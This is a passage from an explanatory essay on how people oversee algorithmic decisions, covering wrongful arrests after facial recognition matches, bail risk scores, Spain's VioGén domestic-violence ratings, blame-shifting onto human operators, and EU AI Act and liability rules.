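- a restaurant employee had described the culprit as a "regular"
- Dillon lived five hours away and had told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach
- a search of automatic licence plate readers had not found his car near the restaurant around the time of the crime.

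If these allegations are true, police made one of the obvious checks and then left out the result. The missing car proves little by itself, since he could have travelled in another one. But it would be unusual for a regular customer to live five hours away, and police could have asked the employee who knew the man by sight how often he came in.

Local news reports put the match at 93%. That score measures how similar the software rates two pictures, not the chance that Dillon was the man. The chance that they show the same person also depends on how clear the picture is, how many faces the software searched and whether the culprit was among them. If four people in the database would score 93% and none of them is the culprit, the chance is zero for all four.

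### Angela Lipps and the fake identity card

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used a fake identity document to steal from banks. They ran the document's photo through face recognition software, which returned a picture that Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, had posted on social media. Officers arrested her in July 2025. Origo, a Hungarian news site that draws on ABC News, reports that she stayed in custody until 24 December, when she was released after the charges were dropped.

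Fargo's police chief at the time later admitted mistakes. His officers had believed that the software had also analysed the banks' security footage, but it had compared only the photo on the fake card. He also pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card may not be the person who used it. A thief can take a stranger's photo from the internet, so even with a perfect match, police would still have needed to find out who had carried the card into the bank.

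Other failures are so far only alleged. Lipps' lawsuit, which seeks $10 million, claims that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the footage, and that police did not properly investigate whether she was that woman. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota and lost her home and car while she was in jail. She and her lawyer eventually produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the times of the thefts. Police could have sought those records before the arrest. The former chief says the department has banned this use of the software.

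### When the match is right and the suspect is wrong

A third case shows the same mistake more clearly. In May 2025, a man on a dating app sent sexual messages and two photos to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. According to the Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the photos through a face search and arrested the man in them, a supermarket manager the article calls Nick.

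The photos were of Nick, but somebody else had taken them from the internet to impersonate him. According to the Trib, there is no evidence that investigators asked for the account's data before the arrest, and those data would have led them to a man previously convicted of the same offence. Officers had identified that man in 2018 by checking his phone number as well as his pictures. Nick spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his children and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. Neither the judge who signed the warrant nor the prosecutors who took up the case asked who had sent the photos.

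More accurate software would not have helped Nick. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, says results are never "matches" and calls the failures "a people problem". The same article describes Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, who was arrested over a stolen car after Jacksonville officers relied on what they took for an 85% match with the photo on a fake licence. According to the ACLU, he spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

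### What the count of wrongful arrests can show

In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, listed 14 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on a false face match. By June the ACLU counted 15, including only cases that had become public. The real number is probably higher, because many suspects never learn that police used a face search, and some innocent people may have pleaded guilty.

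The count of fifteen wrongful arrests can't be turned into an error rate either, because nobody publishes the number of American searches or arrests that followed a match. The list is more useful for showing how the mistakes happen. Yu and Wessler found that a tainted line-up had contributed to at least seven of the arrests, and that police had often ignored visible differences. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect in New York.

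### How a match contaminates a line-up

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at a suspect's picture among several "fillers", pictures of people who police know are innocent. The method works when police found the suspect through something other than appearance. If a fingerprint leads police to a man, and a witness who doesn't know about the fingerprint then picks him out of six photos, police have two separate reasons to suspect him. A witness who was guessing would pick him one time in six.

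Face recognition removes that protection. The software searches millions of people for the one who looks most like the culprit, and police then place that person among five fillers who look less like the culprit. An honest witness will tend to choose the lookalike, whether or not he is guilty. The witness's choice and the software's match both rest on the same resemblance, so police count the same evidence twice when they treat one as confirming the other, as with the radiologist and the AI that had both seen the same shadow on an X-ray.

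An officer who compares the two photos adds just as little. Yu and Wessler say such a comparison was the only confirmation police obtained in the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. By their account, a bank investigator sent a picture of the culprit to a mailing list, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told the first county's police that face recognition software had identified her, but told two other counties only that the culprit was "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation. By then, detectives could not tell that all three cases rested on one search by an unknown person.

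### What the British inspectorate found

British police run more than 300,000 face searches a year. The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a review of them in November 2026. Its announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, says the technology can be valuable and proportionate, but that police must do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries.

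Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that these investigators were also more likely to ask for searches. It cites a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the true figures could be better or worse.

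Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied on facial recognition so heavily that it "led to inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The true number is hard to know because the checks that would reveal such cases often did not happen. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its searches, but only 12 of the 43 forces in LBC's figures had audited at least that share. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

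Inspectors also found that the searches included custody photos that police should already have deleted. Someone police once arrested and released can therefore remain a candidate in every later search.

The software also makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that searches the national database (NPL, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates (how often a search for somebody who is not in the database still returns a candidate).

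| Person searched for | False positive rate | False candidates in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

These rates apply at one threshold. After the laboratory reported the problem in 2024, police raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. They lowered it again within the month because forces complained. The Guardian later reported that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14% at the higher setting. Police had to choose between more leads and fewer false ones, but the extra false leads fell mainly on Asian and Black people, whom nobody had consulted. Inspectors could not establish whether this bias had led to any wrongful arrest. The Home Office plans to replace the algorithm with one that showed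 no significant bias in tests.

Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, says police should limit face searches in the same way as DNA and fingerprints. Both it and Liberty's campaign page *Facial Recognition* cite the case of Alvi Choudhury. After a database search, police arrested him for a burglary in a town he had never visited. The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, including local policies in every force by mid-2027, mandatory training and independent oversight. Ministers have promised legislation and a regulator that could pause deployments.

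### Wrong alerts per scan and per alert

Police in Western Australia tested live face matching in 2026 and reported an incorrect-alert rate of 0.0009%. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives the figures behind that rate: the cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of which were wrong.

share of scans that led to a wrong alert = 8 ÷ 905,000 = 0.0009%

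share of alerts that were wrong = 8 ÷ 209 = 3.8%

The system wrongly flags a passer-by about once in 113,000 scans. Once it has issued an alert, the chance that the alert is wrong is about one in 26. Both figures are correct, but officers need the second because they act on alerts.

The share of alerts that are wrong depends on the base rate, as it does with flagged benefit claims. Suppose the police scanned another 905,000 people and the cameras correctly picked out only 20 wanted people instead of 201. They would still raise about eight wrong alerts, so 8 of 28 alerts, or 29%, would be wrong. Wrong alerts as a share of people scanned would remain 0.0009%. Neither figure includes the wanted people the cameras missed.

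London's Metropolitan Police did better on the same measure. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so 0.5% were wrong.

### The police case

Police want face recognition mainly because it is fast. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying a suspect took about 14 days without a database search and typically minutes with one. In a violent case, 14 days can be long enough for another attack. The factsheet also describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used CCTV pictures to find him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life. Police also use the searches to identify people who are missing or dead.

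Live facial recognition alerts led to 962 arrests in London in a year. The inspectorate accepts that database searches can also protect privacy, because police who get a name from the database need not publish a suspect's picture in the media. The alternatives are also fallible. An officer who thinks he recognises a face on CCTV is relying on resemblance too, and nobody records how often such identifications are wrong.

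The evidence for the overall benefit is weaker. The inspectorate found that forces generally could not show that database searches had improved their performance. The government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live matching, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The Metropolitan Police say a pilot in Croydon scanned almost half a million people with one false alert, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force has not released the full evaluation. South Wales Police say, in a statement in Computer Weekly, that the technology has never caused a wrongful arrest there. That may be true, but a force would need to audit its searches to know.

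Police can act quickly on a face match without skipping any checks. A force that gets a name in minutes instead of 14 days saves almost two weeks, and could spend an afternoon of that time finding out where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

### A match is a lead

Police guidance in Florida, Western Australia and Britain treats a match as a lead, which is a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them. Florida includes this rule in its terms of use, and Western Australia applies it to live alerts. Under the British government's current *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, an officer who receives an alert must form their own reasonable grounds for an arrest. But Florida police arrested Dillon and Nick while such a rule was in force, so officers need a way to tell whether they have followed it.

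Eurasia Review proposes removing the suggested name from the file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. This resembles the test for a benefit refusal, in which the reviewer removes the score. In Nick's case, no reliable evidence would remain. In Dillon's, the line-up would seem to remain, but his photo was in it because of the match, so the line-up would have to be excluded too.

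The test does not exclude everything police find because of a match. If a match leads officers to a house where they find the stolen goods, the goods count as evidence. The odds calculation used for the nurse's loan shows how much more phone records can add than a tainted line-up. Suppose half of such matches are right. A tainted line-up leaves the chance of guilt close to 50%. Now suppose phone records place the suspect near the crime, which would be true of 90% of guilty suspects but only 1% of innocent ones. The odds of guilt rise from 1:1 to 90:1, a probability of about 99%. If the records place him in another state, police should drop him just as readily.

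Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face match, and he sued. Under the 2024 settlement, detectives may not hold a line-up based only on a face match, or ask for an arrest warrant based only on a match and the line-up that followed. They must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it. The department also agreed to audit its past cases. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law.

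The Detroit rule is stronger than a disclaimer because it applies at the moment when an officer asks for a warrant, and somebody else can check whether the required document exists. A supervisor could still sign without reading, so the file should make reading easy. For Dillon, it might have looked like this:

| Question | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Where did the name come from? | Face search of a grainy surveillance photo; the operator's name, the score and the other candidates |
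| What connects him to the crime apart from his appearance? | Nothing yet |
| What counts against him? | Lives 300 miles away; culprit described as a regular; no record of his car |
| Next step | Get the restaurant's payment records; ask staff when the man usually comes in |

A supervisor who read the second row could not properly approve a warrant. When the file later reaches a prosecutor or another police force, the first row helps prevent readers from mistaking a search result for recognition by a person. That row should stay attached even if software summarizes the case.

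An EU rule requires two people to confirm some matches separately, but it may not apply to police. It also would not have helped Dillon, because two people can agree that he looks like the man in the picture.

### The case for letting algorithms guide bail

After police charge someone, a judge must decide whether to release them before trial. In much of the United States, judges see a risk score when they decide. The best-known evidence on these decisions favours the software.

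In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They estimated that, if judges had followed the model, the city could have cut such failures by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures. The city could have achieved gains while also reducing racial disparities. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whose predicted risk was in the top 1%.

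Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which makes any such study difficult. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using differences between judges. Cases are assigned more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the model can pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 to jail as well, and the remaining 80 can be compared with the strict judge's 80. Both groups were released, so their outcomes are known. The study found that the defendants left after the model's selection did better than those the strict judges released.

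These results describe what would happen if judges followed the model's advice. They also assume that the purpose of a bail decision is to prevent missed hearings and new offences, but a judge may consider the defendant's job or children too. Later studies looked at what judges did when they had a tool to use.

### What judges did with the scores

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score. For defendants rated low or moderate risk, the default became release without payment, though judges could override this by giving a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges would have granted immediate release without payment to 90% of defendants if they had followed the recommendations, but they granted it to 29%.

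In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright examined who benefited from the law. Judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in mostly white counties also changed their habits more than judges elsewhere. The gap between Black and white defendants therefore grew after the law, although both groups had the same rule and scoring system. The overrides caused part of this growth. Another part arose because some counties took up the reform and others did not, so a judge who treated every defendant in her own court alike could still have contributed to the wider gap.

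Albright later found that the recommendation affected judges separately from the score. In borderline cases, a recommendation to release raised the share of lenient decisions by around 40%. She suggests that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation is easier to defend than one who relied on her own view. This protection can counter the pressure to detain that Roychowdhury and Adshead described among psychiatrists, but it would be just as strong if the recommendation were wrong.

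Virginia has used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s, partly to find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to defendants with low scores. But the tool did not detectably reduce reoffending or the number of people in prison. Over time judges seemed to use it less, and they declined more than half of its recommendations to keep a low-risk offender out of prison.

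One reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, while judges have traditionally been lenient with the young because they consider them less to blame. The judges departed from the prediction on purpose, so counting those departures as errors would mean judging them by an aim they did not share. Even so, young defendants fared worse relative to older ones than before, and an earlier version of the paper found that racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to use the tool most.

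### Which judges improve on the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined whether bail judges made better decisions by overriding an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than if they had followed it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

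The good judges appeared to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The others tended to overreact to striking events.

Limiting the power to override risk scores to the best judges would be difficult, because it takes many decisions to tell a judge's skill from luck, and a court cannot easily give one judge less discretion than another. A court could more easily require every judge to name the fact behind an override and explain why the score does not already reflect it, and then send judges their own results.

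A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives some support to the judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reported in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) that showing a judge the recommendations of a widely used bail tool did not improve decisions, and that following the tool alone would have made them worse. The tool adds up points for a few facts, such as age and earlier missed hearings, and is much simpler than Kleinberg's model. A court should not buy a simple tool based on results from a complex one. It also should not assume that its judges resemble Dane County's or the 90% when it could run a similar trial.

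### VioGén and the women it rated low-risk

The main worry in American bail courts is that judges override risk scores too often, whereas police in Spain seem to have overridden them too rarely. Since 2007 Spanish officers have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. The officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man and the woman's circumstances. The system then rates the risk that he will attack her again, originally as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme, and the rating determines the minimum protection she receives. Officers may raise the rating but not lower it.

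A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept VioGén's automatic risk rating in 95% of cases. This does not prove neglect, because the rating may usually be right. But an officer who has met the woman reporting abuse may have information that the software lacks, since it has only the answers the officer typed in, sometimes while she was in great distress.

The New York Times wrote in 2024 about Lobna Hemid, whom the system had rated low risk after she reported her husband. He killed her seven weeks later. The newspaper found that current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after the system assessed them. In 55 of the 98 such killings covered by a judicial review, the system had rated the woman at negligible or low risk.

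The ratings may still have been informative. Most women who report violence receive one of the two lowest ratings. If 80% do, which is an assumption, those women account for 56% of the killings and the other 20% account for 44%. A woman in the higher group would then be about three times as likely to be killed. The ratings would help identify women at greater risk, but more than half of the deaths would still come from the group that receives the least protection.

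In January 2025 the Interior Ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2, which revised the assessment and abolished the most misleading rating, "negligible". Every woman with an active case is now rated at least low-risk, which gives some protection to women who would previously have had almost none. The change would not have affected Hemid's rating, which was already low. In a case like hers, an officer has to notice what the questionnaire missed and raise the level.

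Officers would be more likely to do that if they recorded their own view before seeing the rating. If an officer judges the risk to be higher than the rating, the higher level could apply at once until a specialist reviews the case. Extra protection takes police time, and if officers rated everyone as high-risk, there would not be enough patrols for the women who need them most. But the specialist could lower the level within a day or two, so an officer's mistake would lead to only a few unnecessary visits.

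## Assigning responsibility, giving reasons and hearing challenges

If VioGén rates a woman as low-risk and her former partner then kills her, the case file names the officer who accepted the rating, but not the officials who chose the questions, set the protection for each risk level and decided how many cases each officer would handle. An inquiry that starts with the file will therefore tend to blame the officer, who had the least control over the system.

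*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

### When the operator takes the blame

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania took much of the blame for its partial meltdown in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the designers had left out an instrument the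 operators needed, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Operators can also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her inattention doesn't excuse a design that relied on one person staying alert with almost nothing to do.

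Formal rules can shift blame too. Elish notes that American regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault under this standard. A supplier of diagnostic or policing software could try to shift blame in the same way by stating in its instructions that a professional must verify every output, whether or not anyone has time to do so.

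Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard about it, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She infers that moral crumple zones form mostly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. A few chosen cases can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that officers are most likely to take the blame for a system's failure after a killing or a wrongful arrest. Errors in benefit decisions emerge slowly across thousands of files, so the greater danger there is that nobody takes responsibility.

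### When nobody answers

In December 2022 Robert Austin was living in a car in El Paso, Texas, with his young daughter. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, describes how he applied for food stamps, emergency cash and health insurance for her. They qualified, but the state refused them, and he could not reach anyone who could explain why. Legal aid lawyers later traced the refusal to the state's automated eligibility system, which had wrongly turned away thousands of people.

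Elish cites four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. The first is that so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible for the result. The others are that developers treat bugs as inevitable, staff blame the computer, and companies own the software but disclaim liability for it.

Australian officials blamed care assessors for some wrong funding levels, although the assessors had no power to change a level. Applicants also could not find anyone else who would change it.

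### Who must know, change, record and answer for what

To avoid both failures, an organisation can hold people responsible for what they could have known and had the power to change. It should write down who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet has a reason to blame somebody else.

| Role | Must know | May change | Must record | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | What the system predicts, its error rates and its limits | The model, the screen and the instructions | Tests, versions and known faults | Defects and misleading information |
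| Deployer | How the system performs on its own cases | Where and how it uses the system | Impact assessment, logs and decisions | Whether its decisions are lawful |
| Senior owner | Workloads, errors and results of challenges | Thresholds, staffing and targets; whether to suspend | Each of these choices and the reasons | Running the system in that form |
| Reviewer | The evidence in the case and the share of flags that are right | The outcome of the case | First judgement, evidence and reasons | The care taken, given the time and information available |
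| Outside supervisor | Complaints, incidents and a sample of files | Can order a correction or a halt, where the law allows | Findings and whether the deployer acted on them | Ignoring warnings |

The senior owner is a named executive who decides whether the organisation uses the system and on what terms. The AI Act does not require one, but without one, responsibility for the threshold or the caseload can fall to a committee, with no individual accountable for it. British financial regulators can similarly penalise a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

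The outside supervisor may be a regulator, an inspectorate or an ombudsman. The EDPS cites a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate auditors or limit their terms, so that they do not grow too close to the organisations they check.

The next table applies these roles to one wrong decision in each field. Each entry is a failure the party would have to answer for if an investigation found it.

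| Wrong decision | Provider | Deployer | Senior owner | Reviewer | Outside supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis:** no sepsis alert for a sick patient | Overstated the detection rate | Did not test the model on its own patients | Kept it running after poor results | Overlooked plain symptoms | Did not follow up incident reports |
| **Welfare:** Child Benefit stopped after a family holiday | Did not disclose gaps in the travel data | Stopped payment before asking | Moved the payroll check to the end | Ignored evidence of the family's return | Missed a surge in complaints |
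| **Credit:** the nurse refused over a stranger's phone bill | Credit bureau matched the debt to the wrong person | Gave no usable reason | Never sampled automatic refusals | Did not check whose contract it was when she asked | Took no action on repeated bureau errors |
| **Policing:** a man arrested because he resembles the culprit | Presented similarity as certainty | Had no rule requiring independent evidence | Did not audit searches | Left contrary facts out of the warrant request | Did not check whether audits took place |

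Several parties can be at fault, and a finding against the reviewer should not end the inquiry. The EDPS recommends asking why the system allowed the mistake before asking why an employee failed to stop it.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 places the duty of oversight on the deployer rather than the individual reviewer. The deployer must assign competent people, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. Under the text published by the European Commission, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that legally requires registration but is missing from the EU database. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

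The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so it sets no maximum caseload. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional body for privacy staff, reports that teams often use an organisational chart to prove they have assigned oversight. A chart can't show whether anyone can change a decision. Better proof would include each reviewer's training, written authority to override decisions, and daily caseload.

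Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that score people, and life and health insurers. The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
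- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The last item is perhaps the most useful, because it makes an agency decide who will hear complaints before any arrive. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need approval. The Omnibus, published in the EU's official law database, EUR-Lex, now lets deployers refer to parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny.

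Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, an affected person has a right to have the deployer explain clearly what role the AI system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies when the decision affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so a deployer cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision.

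*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. That is a sensible reading of the legal article, but the article does not entitle anyone to a new decision. It also applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, and national law can make exceptions. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the article will have limited effect because the similar right in the GDPR overshadows it.

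Articles 27 and 86 cover only the uses listed in Annex III. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so a hospital need not carry out the rights assessment for software that reads mammograms. If the software missed a woman's cancer, she could not use Article 86 to find out what part it had played, and would have to rely on medical law and the GDPR.

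Articles 26 and 27 apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not name Article 86 among the parts it postponed, so formally the right has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system start only in December 2027, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right until then, and a court may have to decide.

### When defective software injures someone

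The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless, whereas the AI Act does not provide compensation. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, explains that the directive extends to AI and other software and covers psychological harm.

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive was corrected to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December, the date that Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. By early September only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Northern Ireland must also implement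 it, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day warns that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. Diagnostic software changes often, so it may become subject to the new rules sooner than the scanner it runs on.

A patient who sues a manufacturer because its software failed to mark a tumour has to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, for example because it missed far more cancers than the manufacturer stated. One missed tumour does not prove a defect, because all screening misses some cancers. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, and the manufacturer can then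 try to disprove this. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that the directive has a special time limit for injuries that take years to appear, as harm from a missed cancer may.

The directive also provides some protection against the moral crumple zone. Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes an injured patient the same compensation even if someone else, such as a radiologist, contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may still be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

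The directive will seldom help people in the other fields. National Law Review's *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive* (2024) quotes the directive's purpose as compensating people for physical injury or damage to property. Under the directive's preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. A family without Child Benefit or an applicant without a loan would normally need another route, such as the GDPR, which allows compensation for unlawful use of personal data. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault for harm from AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

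### Negligence and due process

In common-law countries such as Britain, Australia and the United States, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. This test suits medical injuries. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, so a patient can claim from the hospital without proving which manager or doctor was most to blame.

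Negligence law works badly for benefits and credit decisions because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, and often reluctant to impose a duty of care on agencies that administer a statutory scheme. In 2007, for example, the English Court of Appeal held that the Child Support Agency owed no such duty to a family who said its incompetence had cost them maintenance payments.

Due process is an American constitutional rule that government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. A person who challenges a decision under this rule does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A court can stop the loss before it happens and make the agency change its procedure for everyone. But the rule does not bind private lenders, and damages are hard to win, as the claimants against MiDAS's supervisors found. British courts reach some of the same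 results through a duty of procedural fairness. Benefit claimants there can usually appeal to an independent tribunal after the DWP has reconsidered its decision.

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is the leading American case on the timing of a hearing. New York City let welfare recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but they could appear in person only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the city had to hold the hearing before stopping payments, because an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting, and searching for food and shelter makes it harder to fight the decision. The city also had to give notice and reasons, let recipients speak and question adverse witnesses, and use a decision-maker who had not taken part in the original decision.

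Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Those benefits did not depend on poverty, and the decisions relied largely on medical records. The Court weighed how much the person stood to lose, how likely a mistake was, how much a better procedure would reduce that risk, and what that procedure would cost the government. An agency without a constitutional duty can weigh the same factors. They favour a hearing before benefits stop when software that produces many false flags threatens somebody's only income.

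The Contrarian also cites a 1988 American law that bars agencies from cutting off a person's benefits because of a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond. It argues that agencies often follow such rules only in form, by sending a notice that gives the reason as a code nobody can dispute.

### A challenge that can succeed

Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana, missed an appointment to renew her health cover because she was in hospital, and the state's automated system cancelled her cover for missing it. She won her appeal in 2009, the day after she died.

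A fairer notice to someone in her position might read: "Our records show that you missed your renewal appointment on 4 March. Because of this, we plan to end your health cover on 30 April. If you were ill, or if our record is wrong, call this number. Your cover will continue until we decide." She would learn the reason, the data behind it and the date her cover is due to end, and the agency would be asking for information she can supply. The agency should also let her see the rest of the data it used and correct any mistakes.

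A new reviewer should then hear the challenge. Like the first, they should read the evidence before the software's output and have the power to reach a different result.

The agency, like the claimant, needs a deadline. If it promises an answer within 21 days and misses that date, the benefit should continue until it decides.

Suspending the harm is harder in other fields. A rejected loan applicant has no payments to continue, so the lender should decide the challenge quickly and correct the file. A night in jail cannot be undone, so the check has to come before the warrant is issued. The suspect is not there to object at that stage, so police must give the judge the facts in the suspect's favour. For an urgent diagnosis, the equivalent is a rapid second opinion while the patient can still be treated.

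A successful challenge should also help people who did not make one. The EDPS warns that when an organisation reviews only a sample of cases, people outside the sample may have no immediate route to redress. In a case like Young's, the agency could compare missed appointments with hospital admissions, restore cover for everyone who missed an appointment while in hospital, and tell them so. If the agency decides not to run this search, the senior owner should have to explain why in writing.

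### Secrecy, cost and defensive decisions

Agencies often say that detailed reasons would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection, which has some force for the rules that select claims for checking. If people knew that the software never flagged claims below a certain amount, some would stay just below it. But an agency can keep that rule secret and still tell a claimant which record about her it believes is wrong. An honest person can't answer an accusation without knowing the evidence, but once accused, she gains little by learning why the software chose her file. If a secret rule matters to the decision itself, a tribunal or regulator can examine it in private. Unannounced random checks also limit what a fraudster can gain from knowing the rules.

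Cost is a more serious objection. Suppose an agency plans to stop 10,000 payments of £100 a week, and 2,000 people challenge the decision. At two hours each and £40 an hour, the reviews cost £160,000. If payments continue for the six weeks it takes to decide, the agency pays the challengers £1.2 million. If half of them win, it owed them £600,000 anyway, and the other £600,000 is at risk, though it may recover some. Deciding within three weeks would cut the amount at risk by £300,000, almost twice what the reviews cost. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court also pointed to prompt hearings as a way to limit the expense.

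Justice Hugo Black, who dissented in *Goldberg*, predicted that if agencies found it hard to stop payments, they would investigate applicants for longer before paying them. That would hurt people like Robert Austin, who had no payments to protect. An agency can reduce the risk by setting a deadline for deciding new applications too, but only if it has enough staff to meet it.

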